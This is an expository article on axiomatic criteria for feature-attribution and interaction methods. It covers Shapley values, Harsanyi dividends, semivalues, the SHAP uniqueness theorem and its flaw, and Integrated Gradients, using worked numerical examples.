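# Criteria for feature-attribution and interaction methods, and when they single out one method

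## Background: scores, baselines, games and criteria

A feature-attribution method explains a machine-learning model's output on a single input by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed to that output. For a model that rates loan applications, the features might be salary, debts and past bankruptcies; for an image classifier, they are usually pixels. Interaction methods also score groups of features, measuring each group's joint effect beyond the effects of its smaller subgroups. A method's order, k, is the size of the largest group it scores, so attribution methods have order k = 1.

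Suppose a lender's model lowers an applicant's score for a low salary only when debts are also high. A method of order 2 can assign this penalty to the pair. An attribution method scores only single features, so it has to assign the penalty to salary, to debts, or partly to each, and the model doesn't determine the proportions.

Long before machine-learning researchers faced this problem, economists asked how to divide the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands, and game theorists asked how to divide what a team earns. Both wrote down properties that a division should have and proved which rules have them. Machine-learning researchers adopted the properties and many of the rules, with features in place of participants. They usually call such a property an axiom. A plainer word is criterion, meaning a property that a method must have for every model it applies to.

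### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. One recalled a loan denial for which one method scored a bankruptcy as contributing to the denial and another scored it as counting against the denial. Almost all of them thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, so they counted results as conflicting when the top features, the rankings or the signs differed. In a separate survey, the researchers showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know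 how to resolve the conflict. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that two methods can also agree without either being faithful to the model.

Experiments give limited help in choosing an attribution method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered testing methods for image models by altering the pixels with the highest scores and measuring how far the output drops. But the altered picture may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. Almost every test they considered failed to distinguish a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of altering the data, so they turned to criteria. Researchers have since proposed many more metrics for the quality of explanations, but Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using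 Functional Decomposition*, cite studies in which the metrics disagree about which method is best.

### Baselines and the game behind a prediction

Measuring a feature's contribution requires a comparison case in which the feature is absent. But a model that takes ten inputs cannot run on nine, so many methods use a baseline, a reference input x' whose feature values stand for "feature absent". Sundararajan and colleagues justify this by analogy with blame: people who blame an outcome on a cause compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and an all-zero embedding vector for text.

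Given an input x and a baseline x', every set S of features has a mixed input x_S, in which the features in S take their values from x and the rest take theirs from x'. Running the model F on the mixed input yields a number for the set:

v(S) = F(x_S) − F(x').

The rule v, called the value function, defines what counts as the model's output when only the features in S are present. Game theorists call any such rule a cooperative game if it assigns zero to the empty set, which v does because F(x') is subtracted. The features are the players, v(S) is what the group S achieves by itself, and the full set N achieves F(x) − F(x'), the total to be divided among the players.

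A small model makes this concrete. Let

F(x1, x2) = 2x1 + 3x2 + x1²x2,

with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1). The output at the baseline is 0 and the output at the input is 4 + 3 + 4 = 11. With only feature 1 present the model computes F(2, 0) = 4, and with only feature 2 present it computes F(0, 1) = 3. Together the two features bring in 11, which is 4 more than they bring in separately.

All of these numbers are relative to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use the model x1x2 at the input (1, 1) as an example. With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and another standard method both give each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second feature differs between baseline and input. Both answers are correct for their respective baselines. Some value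 functions don't use a single fixed baseline. One averages the model's output over many baselines drawn from data, and another averages it over cases that share the input's values on S. In general, these two are equal only if the features are statistically independent. Unless stated otherwise, v below means the single-baseline version.

### Four criteria

φ_i denotes the score of feature i. Four criteria recur in the literature, each with one form for the game v and one for the model F. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) state the criteria for models and give a reason for each.

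*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the change in output, φ_1 + … + φ_n = F(x) − F(x'). For games, this change is v(N) and the criterion is called efficiency. In the example, the two scores must total 11. A simple and popular method that multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient at the input does not satisfy completeness. The gradient at (2, 1) is (6, 7), so the scores are 12 and 7, which total 19. For an interaction method, the sum includes every group that has a score.

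*Linearity* requires φ(aF + bG) = aφ(F) + bφ(G) for any two models F and G and any weights a and b. If a bank averages the outputs of two models, the scores for the averaged model must be the averages of the two sets of scores. Sundararajan and Najmi reason that attribution forces a linear description onto a model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model has.

The *null feature* criterion requires a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output. In a game, player i is null if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. If we add a third input x3 to the example without changing the formula, φ_3 must be 0 whatever value x3 takes, and an interaction method must also give 0 to every group that includes x3. Many authors call this criterion "dummy", but Gevaert and Saeys reserve that word for the stronger requirement that a player who adds the same amount to every group should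 receive that amount, whether or not it is zero.

*Symmetry* requires equal scores for interchangeable features. In a model, features i and j are interchangeable if swapping x_i and x_j leaves F unchanged and the two features have equal values at the input and equal values at the baseline. In a game, they are interchangeable if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S that contains neither. The features of the model x1x2 are interchangeable at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, so symmetry and completeness together require a score of 1/2 for each. Some authors use "symmetry" for the stronger property of anonymity, under which relabelling the features only relabels the scores.

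### Dividends

Completeness fixes the total but is silent on where the total comes from. For that, game theory has the dividend: the part of v(S) that no smaller group inside S already produces. A single feature's dividend is v({i}). A pair's dividend is v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}), the surplus from having both. In general,

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S,

where |S| is the number of features in S. The alternating signs correct for double counting. With three features, subtracting the three pairs takes away each single feature's own effect twice, so the formula adds it back once. John Harsanyi introduced the quantity into game theory in 1963, and combinatorics knows it as the Möbius transform.

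The value v(S) is the sum of the dividends a(T) over all T ⊆ S. Substituting the definition of a(T) into this sum gives, for each R ⊆ S, one v(R) term for every set T with R ⊆ T ⊆ S, with sign (−1)^(|T|−|R|). If S has m more features than R, then C(m, j) of these sets have j more features than R, where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. The coefficient of v(R) is therefore Σ C(m, j)(−1)^j = (1 − 1)^m, which is 1 when m = 0 and 0 otherwise. Only the term with R = S remains, so the sum equals v(S).

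Dividends can be simpler than the list of group values they come from. In a three-player game from Gevaert and Saeys, the players achieve 1, 2 and 4 alone. Players 1 and 2 together achieve 3, players 1 and 3 achieve 5, players 2 and 3 achieve 7, and all three achieve 8. The only nonzero dividends are the solo dividends of 1, 2 and 4 and a joint dividend of 1 for players 2 and 3. Player 1 therefore adds exactly 1 to any group and does not interact with the other players.

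For the two-feature model the full account is as follows.

| Features present (S) | Mixed input x_S | v(S) | Dividend a(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| feature 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| feature 2 | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| both | (2, 1) | 11 | 4 |

Methods that meet the first three criteria must agree on the solo dividends. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove that completeness and the null feature criterion already determine the scores of any model that depends on one feature. That feature gets the whole change in output and the others get zero. So the term 2x1 gets the scores (4, 0), the term 3x2 gets (0, 3), and linearity adds them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau regard this rigidity as a fault and would keep only linearity. The methods differ over the remaining 4, which the term x1²x2 produces and which neither feature can produce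 alone. The Shapley value, the best-known rule from game theory, gives each feature 2, for final scores of 6 and 5. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 twice as much of the 4 as feature 2, because x1 is squared in the term, for final scores of 6⅔ and 4⅓. A method of order 2 can assign the 4 to the pair, but the same difficulty arises when a model has a dividend for three features.

### What a uniqueness result establishes

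A uniqueness result is a theorem that exactly one method in a stated class of methods meets every criterion on a list for every model in a stated class of models. The proof must show that this method meets the criteria and that any method in its class that meets them gives the same scores.

Logically, this is an equivalence, since a method in the class meets the criteria if and only if it is the favoured method. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, describe the corresponding theorems of decision theory as "no more than equivalence results", although they go on to propose uses for them. Any reason to accept the criteria is also a reason to accept the method, but the equivalence adds no further reason. Someone who dislikes the method's scores can consistently reject a criterion or the class. It also matters whether the criteria are logically independent,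 meaning that none follows from the others. Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory*, treats this question as part of any such study. If a criterion is independent of the rest, other methods in the class meet the remaining criteria once it is dropped.

In the example, completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion allow any scores of the form (4 + t, 7 − t), including absurd ones such as 104 and −93. Symmetry is meant to determine t, but whether it does depends on which form is adopted. In the game generated by the term x1²x2, each feature achieves 0 alone and both achieve 4 together, so the players are interchangeable and the game form of symmetry requires t = 2. The model form does not apply, because the formula x1²x2 changes when x1 and x2 are swapped, so t remains undetermined without a further condition.

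Sundararajan and colleagues narrow the choice of method by considering only path methods, which add up the model's gradient along a path from baseline to input. They prove that only the straight path, which defines Integrated Gradients, preserves symmetry. They also note that a method outside this class, which averages over several paths, can meet the same criteria but give different scores. For the model min(x1, x2), with a zero baseline and the input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to the first feature, while an average over paths that switch on one feature at a time assigns 1/2 to each. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

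### Three views of what the criteria can settle

Several leading methods now have their own uniqueness theorems, which use largely overlapping criteria. Can one set of criteria yield all of these methods, and if so, what does a uniqueness theorem still establish?

One view is that the right criteria single out one method. Advocates of the Shapley value have long argued this, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue similarly that Integrated Gradients is the canonical path method. On this view, any rival method must break a criterion worth keeping or fall outside the class worth considering, and the task is to show which.

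In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) argue that the methods share one definition of interactions and differ in how they distribute them among features or groups. They extend the dividend to continuous inputs, call the result the synergy function, and describe each method by its distribution rule. Because different combinations of criteria each single out a different rule, they think a single best method is unlikely and would choose one according to the application.

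Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the choice that matters is how to build the game v, which comes before any criterion applies. Shapley's theorem takes v as given, but a machine-learning model does not come with one. They list published methods that all use the Shapley formula but build v differently, and that give very different scores for the same prediction, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". Even the undisputed part of the two-feature example depends on this choice. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the solo dividends from 4 and 3 to 2 and 4 and the joint dividend from 4 to 3, so the total to be divided is 9.

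## The case that fair-division criteria select the Shapley value

Suppose the lender has chosen a baseline, which fixes the game v. The case for a single correct method then rests on Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem that only one rule satisfies completeness, linearity, the null feature criterion and symmetry in every game.

Shapley used three axioms. As stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, one of them combines completeness with the null feature criterion. It requires that if only the players in a group T ever affect v, their scores add up to v(T). If T is the full set N, this is completeness. If T leaves out one null player, the scores in T already add up to v(N), so the null player's score must be zero.

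### The formula

Let the features arrive one at a time in a random order, with all n! orders equally likely. If feature i arrives when the features in S are already present, it changes the value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which game theorists call its marginal contribution to S. The Shapley value of i is the average of these changes over all orders. Exactly |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! of the orders put the features in S, and no others, before i. Hence

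φ_i(v) = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N that do not contain i.

Writing for economists in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) explained the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

The model 2x1 + 3x2 + x1²x2 has two features, so there are only two orders to consider. If feature 1 arrives first, it adds 4 and feature 2 then adds 7. If feature 2 arrives first, it adds 3 and feature 1 then adds 8. The averages are 6 for feature 1 and 5 for feature 2, which total 11.

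### Why no other rule meets all four criteria

The proof builds every game from simple ones called unanimity games. For a non-empty group R, the unanimity game u_R assigns 1 to any group that contains all of R and 0 to every other group. For example, the model x1x2 at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline generates the unanimity game for {1, 2}.

The first step is to show that every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The value v(S) is the sum of the dividends a(R) over all R ⊆ S, and u_R(S) is 1 when R ⊆ S and 0 otherwise, so v = Σ a(R)u_R. A game on n players is a list of 2^n − 1 numbers, one for each non-empty group, and there are 2^n − 1 unanimity games. The unanimity games therefore form a basis, so each game has only one such expansion. The example expands to 4u_{1} + 3u_{2} + 4u_{1,2}.

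All rules that meet the criteria give the same scores for u_R. A player outside R never changes the value, so the null feature criterion gives that player 0. Completeness then requires the scores of R's members to sum to 1. Any two members are interchangeable, because a group that lacks both has value 0 and still has value 0 after either one joins. Symmetry therefore gives each member the same score, 1/|R|.

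Linearity extends this to all games:

φ_i(v) = Σ a(R)/|R|, summed over all R that contain i.

Every dividend is split equally among the members of the group that produces it. No step allowed a choice, so at most one rule can meet the four criteria. Gevaert and Saeys give this proof, which they base on one that Pradeep Dubey published in 1975.

The average over arrival orders meets these criteria, so at least one rule does. In every order, the changes add up to v(N) and a null player changes the value by zero. The average is also linear in v. If i and j are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages agree. The order formula and the dividend formula must then give the same scores. We can also see this directly, because a member of R changes the value of u_R only when it arrives last among the members of R, which happens in a fraction 1/|R|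 of the orders.

Shapley values are often quick to calculate from dividends. In Gevaert and Saeys's three-player game, players 2 and 3 have solo dividends of 2 and 4 and split their joint dividend of 1 equally, so the three players' Shapley values are 1, 2½ and 4½.

The theorem imposes its criteria on every conceivable game, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that they single out the Shapley value of v even if they apply only to games built by adding and subtracting the subgames of v. A subgame counts only the members of some fixed group. For a model with a baseline, this means holding the other features at their baseline values. The lender, who has one model and one applicant, therefore has to accept the criteria only for close relatives of that model.

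### Loosening the criteria one at a time

Weber (1988), in *Probabilistic values for games*, showed how much each criterion narrows the choice of value by starting from linearity and adding requirements until only the Shapley value was left.

Linearity alone allows any weighted sum of the group values, φ_i(v) = Σ c_S v(S), with weights that may differ from player to player. One such rule scores each player by the average value of the groups that include that player. In the three-player game of Gevaert and Saeys, this rule gives player 1 a score of 4.25, although player 1 adds exactly 1 to any group. If the value of every group containing player 2 rises by 3 because player 2 becomes more productive, player 1's score rises to 5.75, even though player 1's contribution has not changed.

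The null feature criterion excludes such rules. For any non-empty group T without i, player i is null in the game where T and T ∪ {i} have value 1 and all other groups have value 0. The criterion requires i to receive zero in that game, so the weights on T and T ∪ {i} must sum to zero. This holds for every such T, so the rule reduces to a weighted sum of player i's marginal contributions.

Two further criteria turn the weighted sum into a weighted average. The dummy criterion, the stronger form of the null feature criterion, makes the weights sum to 1. Weber's monotonicity criterion makes the weights nonnegative by requiring that no score be negative in a game where adding players never lowers the value. For example, suppose a group has value 1 if it strictly contains T and 0 otherwise. A player who is not in T changes the value only by joining exactly T, so that player's score is the weight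 on T. Weber calls the resulting rules probabilistic values because each score is a player's expected marginal contribution to a randomly drawn group. The probabilities may differ between players.

The next criterion to add is completeness. Weber proved that a probabilistic value is complete if and only if it is a random-order value, meaning an average over arrival orders in which some orders may be likelier than others. The Shapley value treats all orders as equally likely. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) note in *Beyond Shapley Values* that this distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least about which features come first.

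Monotonicity matters here because completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion allow any division of each dividend among its group, as long as the shares add up to 1. Il Idrissi and colleagues call the rules with non-negative shares the Harsanyi set. Some of these rules correspond to no distribution over orders. For example, a rule could give feature 1 the whole dividend of {1, 2} and feature 2 the whole dividend of {1, 2, 3}. Feature 1 would then always have to arrive after feature 2, and feature 2 would always have to arrive last of the three, which is impossible. For the model x1·max(x2, x3) at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3} each have a dividend of 1, and the group of all three features has a dividend of −1. This rule therefore gives feature 2 a score of −1, although switching it on never lowers the output.

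If we add anonymity, the stronger form of symmetry, instead of completeness, the weight on a group depends only on its size, and the rule is a semivalue. Plain symmetry would not be enough, because it equalises the members' scores within a unanimity game but does not require the members of {1, 2} to score the same in their game as the members of {3, 4} do in theirs. In Shapley's theorem, completeness makes these scores equal by fixing the total score in each unanimity game at 1.

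The Banzhaf value, which political scientists use to measure voting power, is the semivalue that weights all groups without i equally. For the model x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, feature 1 makes a difference to only one of the four groups without it, the one containing both other features. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, for a total of 3/4, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue that satisfies 2-efficiency, which requires that if two players merge into one, the merged player's score equals the sum of their separate scores. Merging features 2 and 3 leaves a two-player game in which each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, which is 1/4 + 1/4. The merged player's Shapley value is also 1/2, but the separate Shapley values of features 2 and 3 add up to 2/3. Recoding two inputs as one can therefore lower their combined Shapley score without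 changing the model's behaviour.

| Criteria required | Rules that remain | Possible scores in the two-feature example |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Any weighted sums of group values | Any two numbers |
| Linearity, null feature | Weighted sums of marginal contributions | Any two numbers |
| Linearity, null feature, completeness | Any division of each dividend within its group | (4 + t, 7 − t) for any t |
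| Linearity, dummy, monotonicity | Probabilistic values | Feature 1 from 4 to 8, feature 2 from 3 to 7 |
| Linearity, dummy, monotonicity, completeness | Random-order values | (4 + t, 7 − t) with t from 0 to 4 |
| Linearity, dummy, monotonicity, anonymity | Semivalues | (4 + 4q, 3 + 4q) with q from 0 to 1 |
| Linearity, dummy, monotonicity, anonymity, 2-efficiency | Banzhaf value | (6, 5) |
| Linearity, dummy, anonymity, completeness | Shapley value | (6, 5) |

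In the row for semivalues, q is the weight on the case where the other feature is already present. Completeness requires 7 + 8q = 11, so q = 1/2. The Banzhaf and Shapley values are always equal when there are only two features. Monotonicity is missing from the last row because the other criteria there imply it.

### Whether the scores must add up

*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (2024) presents the Shapley value as the rule that is both a random-order value and a semivalue. An advocate of the Shapley value therefore has to defend both completeness, which the other semivalues don't satisfy, and equal treatment. Some researchers challenge equal treatment, for instance because they want causes to come before their effects in the ordering, but such challenges are part of the wider dispute over whether these criteria suit models at all.

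Weber thought that whether scores should satisfy completeness depends on their purpose. Shares should add up to the payoff if players are dividing it, but he saw no reason to expect the scores to add up to anything if each player is assessing his own prospects in the game. *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (Dubey, Neyman and Weber, 1979) studies the rules that satisfy the other criteria when completeness is not required.

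Machine-learning researchers have taken up these rules, first for data valuation, which scores training examples by their contribution to a model's performance. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, describe completeness as more controversial than the other three criteria, since tasks such as finding bad data use only the ranking of the scores. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, brought semivalues to feature attribution. They found that giving more weight to contributions to small groups, which helps to detect mislabelled training examples, does not always help in feature attribution. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) cites experiments in which semivalues other than Shapley's often did better in downstream tasks, and describes completeness as a normalisation step that many regard as redundant when only rankings matter.

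Yet completeness can affect the ranking of features as well as the scale of their scores. In the model x1x2x3 + 0.3x4, with a zero baseline and every input equal to 1, feature 4 gets 0.3 under both the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value. The Shapley value gives each of the other features 0.33, so feature 4 ranks last, while the Banzhaf value gives them 0.25 each, so feature 4 ranks first. A user who drops completeness because only the ranking matters therefore has to choose among semivalues that rank the features differently. *WeightedSHAP* includes a general theorem that two semivalues are identical if their scores have the same total in every game.

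There are many semivalues to choose from. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* identifies each one with a probability distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, provided the semivalue covers games of every size and its scores do not change when null players join. A feature's score is its expected marginal contribution when a number p is drawn from the distribution and each other feature is included independently with probability p. If p is always 1/2, the result is the Banzhaf value. If p is uniform, the result is the Shapley value, because the included features form a group S with probability |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, which is the weight of S in Shapley's formula.

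Il Idrissi and colleagues, by contrast, would keep completeness, because it ties the scores to the quantity the user wants to explain, and they give the other criteria little weight. They consider any random-order value or member of the Harsanyi set a legitimate starting point, and users may pick one to suit the study. The best reply to both camps from an advocate of the Shapley value is that a score in an explanation is usually a share of the quantity being explained. A rejected applicant who asks why the model's output fell by 11 points wants an account of all 11, and without a reason to favour some features over others, equal treatment is the natural default. This reply is much weaker for a user who only wants to find the features worth measuring again.

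### Young's theorem

Linearity is the least intuitive of the four criteria, and the Shapley value can be derived without it. Young (1985), in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games*, replaced linearity and the null feature criterion with one principle, now usually called strong monotonicity. If a game changes so that a player's contribution to every group rises or stays the same, the player's score must not fall. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only symmetric and complete rule with this property. He had cost allocation in mind, where the game keeps changing and a participant who contributes more should not lose by it. Strong monotonicity compares a player's scores in two games, whereas Weber's monotonicity concerns the sign of the scores in a single game.

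Young's principle implies that a player's score depends only on the player's own marginal contributions, because if these are the same in two games, neither score can be lower than the other. In the game where every group has value 0, symmetry and completeness give every player a score of 0. A null player's marginal contributions are all 0 in any game, just as they are in this one, so a null player always gets 0.

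The rest follows by induction on the number of non-zero dividends. Suppose a player is missing from at least one group with a non-zero dividend. Deleting the dividends of all groups without that player leaves the player's contributions unchanged and produces a game with fewer non-zero dividends, in which the player already gets the Shapley value. The players who belong to every group with a non-zero dividend are interchangeable, so they share what is left equally, as they do under the Shapley value.

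### SHAP and its missing criterion

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this result to a large audience with SHAP, a family of methods for computing Shapley values of model predictions. By October 2025 the paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar. Lundberg and Lee represent an input by M on/off switches, such as one for each patch of an image. A mapping h_x turns any setting of the switches into an input for the model. An additive feature attribution method explains the model with a linear function of the switches, g(z') = φ_0 + Σ φ_i z'_i. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods have this form, and they required a method of this form to satisfy three properties.

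*Local accuracy* requires g to equal the model's output at the input x. This is completeness when φ_0 is the output with every switch off. *Missingness* gives a score of 0 to any feature whose switch is off in x itself. *Consistency* is Young's monotonicity applied to models. If a feature contributes at least as much in model f' as in model f at every setting of the switches, its score for f' must be at least as large as its score for f. According to Lundberg and Lee's Theorem 1, only the Shapley value has all three properties. They concluded that methods not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency.

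They then applied the theorem to LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs on altered inputs. LIME's designers had chosen the fitting weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the fit return Shapley values. A setting with s of the M switches on gets weight (M − 1)/[C(M, s)·s·(M − s)].

The three properties do not include symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee held that consistency implies it and gave a short proof in their supplementary material. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, van Batenburg (2025) found that the proof fails because a step that swaps two features assumes symmetry. His counterexample is a method that switches off the present features one after another in a fixed order and scores each by the resulting drop in output. It satisfies all three properties, since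 the scores add up to the full change, missing features get 0, and a feature's score cannot fall when its contributions grow. Yet if either of two features alone yields 1 and both together yield 3, the one switched off first gets 2 and the other gets 1, although they are interchangeable. In the example from the lender's game, switching off feature 1 first gives scores of 8 and 3.

*Marginalist and efficient values for TU games* (Khmelnitskaya, 1999), an earlier game theory paper, indicates how much the omission leaves open. It proved that for three or more players, the random-order values are exactly the rules that satisfy Young's monotonicity, completeness and the null feature criterion. With two players, some non-linear rules also satisfy all three. One such rule gives player 1 the smaller of its two marginal contributions and player 2 the larger of its two, so the scores in the two-feature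 example are 4 and 7.

SHAP's three properties are weaker still, because missingness covers only features that are absent from the input. Unlike the null feature criterion, it does not cover a feature that is present but has no effect on the model. One of Khmelnitskaya's examples is a rule that takes the scores from a fixed order and adds constants that sum to zero (1/2 and −1/2 for two features that are both present). Applied to models, this rule is locally accurate and consistent, but it gives non-zero scores to the inputs of a model whose output never changes. Symmetry excludes the rule, since all the features of such a model are interchangeable.

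Restoring symmetry was not enough to repair the theorem, because no method can satisfy local accuracy, missingness and a symmetry criterion that also covers missing features. Van Batenburg considers an input with feature 1 present and feature 2 missing, and a model that outputs 1 with either feature on and 2 with both. Missingness requires feature 2 to get 0, and symmetry then requires feature 1 to get 0 too, because the features are interchangeable. But local accuracy requires feature 1 to get the whole output of 1. His *restricted symmetry* therefore compares only features that are present in the input, and only over groups of such features.

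He narrowed the condition that consistency uses in the same way. The original version compares the two models at all settings of the switches, including settings that turn on features the input lacks. *Restricted consistency* compares them only over groups of features that are present. This makes the property stronger, because more pairs of models meet the condition.

The printed formula also needed two corrections. Its weights count all M switches, including those for missing features. They are also the weights for groups without feature i, although the sum runs over groups that contain it. Van Batenburg gives an example with two features present, one missing and a total change of 2. The printed formula gives scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but the correct scores are 1, 1 and 0.

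With these changes he proved that local accuracy, missingness, restricted symmetry and restricted consistency single out the Shapley value. He turns each model into a game among the features that are present, matches the properties to Young's, and applies Young's theorem. The proof assumes that different switch settings always produce different inputs, which is not true when a feature's value equals its baseline. The error in Theorem 1 therefore undermines the argument that consistency and local accuracy alone disqualify every competitor, but not the Shapley value itself. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) still repeats the older version of the theorem, with three properties. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead rely on the four classical criteria, including symmetry, in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*.

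Van Batenburg's proof also shows that, under restricted consistency, two models get the same scores at an input if they generate the same game there, however much they differ elsewhere. At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the models x1²x2 and x1x2² output 1 when both features are on and 0 otherwise, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2 in both models.

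## The case that criteria for smooth models select Integrated Gradients

The Shapley value uses only the model's outputs at the mixed inputs, which are the corners of a box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners. The model's behaviour inside the box doesn't affect the scores. But a salary can take any value between the baseline and the applicant's own, and the model has an output for each. Advocates of Integrated Gradients (IG) want the scores to reflect the behaviour inside the box, and several sets of criteria that use this behaviour each single out IG.

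### Adding up the gradient along a path

The gradient at the input alone can miss a feature's effect. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-input network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so multiplying the gradient by the feature's value gives a score of 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0.

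A path method adds up the gradient at every point on the way from baseline to input. Let γ(t) be a continuous, piecewise smooth path with γ(0) = x' and γ(1) = x. The score of feature i is

A_i = ∫ ∂F/∂x_i(γ(t)) · γ_i'(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

Over each small step along the path γ, each feature's score changes by the model's slope in that feature's direction times the distance the feature moved. By the chain rule, these amounts sum over the features to the change in F(γ(t)) over that step. Integrated over the whole path, the changes total F(γ(1)) − F(γ(0)) = F(x) − F(x'), so the scores satisfy completeness. This is the fundamental theorem of line integrals, which holds for every path if the model is smooth. Linearity and the null feature criterion also hold, because derivatives are linear and a feature with no effect has a slope of zero everywhere.

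IG uses the straight path, γ(t) = x' + t(x − x'), on which each feature moves at a constant speed:

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) ∫ ∂F/∂x_i(x' + t(x − x')) dt.

In the two-feature example, the straight path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) is (2t, t). The slope of 2x1 + 3x2 + x1²x2 is 2 + 2x1x2 = 2 + 4t² in the direction of feature 1 and 3 + x1² = 3 + 4t² in the direction of feature 2. Therefore

IG_1 = 2 ∫ (2 + 4t²) dt = 2(2 + 4/3) = 20/3,

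IG_2 = 1 ∫ (3 + 4t²) dt = 3 + 4/3 = 13/3,

which total 11.

Other paths divide the 11 differently. A path that first raises feature 1 to the value 2 and then raises feature 2 to the value 1 gives scores of 4 and 7. The opposite order gives 8 and 3. These scores are the features' marginal contributions in the two arrival orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average, over all n! orders, of the path methods that follow the edges of the box.

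Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, illustrate the scores for the model x1x2 as areas in the unit square, using a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Feature 1's score is the area under the path and feature 2's score is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so the two features score equally, while a path that runs below the line gives feature 2 the higher score.

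IG also takes relatively little computation. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum and find that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are usually enough to get within 5% of the true value. By comparison, adding the pixels of a 100 by 100 image one at a time, in just one order, takes 10,000 runs of the model.

### The origin in cost sharing

IG is a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Here F(x) is the cost of meeting the demands x1, …, xn, and the baseline is zero demand. The rule follows from the Shapley value if we cut each demand into many tiny parts and treat every part as a player. When the parts arrive in random order, those already present are almost exactly a scaled-down copy of the full set of demands, tx for some t between 0 and 1. A tiny part of demand i therefore adds the marginal cost ∂F/∂x_i(tx), and its expected contribution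 is the average of this quantity over t. This average is a price per unit of demand i, and multiplying it by x_i gives the IG formula with a zero baseline.

The two methods thus apply the same idea to different players. The Shapley value adds salary all at once, whereas IG adds it a little at a time, alongside small amounts of every other feature.

Economists have proved many uniqueness theorems for the Aumann–Shapley rule since the early 1980s. Sundararajan and colleagues drew on the cost-sharing literature to argue for IG in 2017, but their argument rests on two claims that are false as stated. The first is that path methods are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, the null feature criterion and *implementation invariance*, which requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. They cited a 2004 theorem by the economist Eric Friedman for this claim.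 The second, for which they offered a proof, is that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

### Why symmetry does not force a straight path

Symmetry constrains the path only for pairs of features that have equal values at the baseline and equal values at the input. Lerma and Lucas proved that a path whose coordinates always move in one direction treats such a pair equally in every symmetric model if and only if the pair's coordinates stay equal along the whole path.

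A rival method can therefore use the straight path where symmetry applies and a curved one elsewhere. Lerma and Lucas gave an example, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give a simpler one:

γ_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i − x'_i) · t^((x_i − x'_i)²).

Features with the same starting and finishing values move together on this path, so symmetric features get equal scores. But in the two-feature example, the path is (2t⁴, t), so feature 1 lags behind and then catches up. The scores are 7 5/9 and 3 4/9, while IG gives 6⅔ and 4⅓.

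Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger form of symmetry. If a model is symmetric in two features, then swapping their values at both the input and the baseline must swap their scores. This doesn't single out IG either, because a method can satisfy it by following the edges of the box for one particular input-baseline pair and its mirror image, and the straight line for every other pair.

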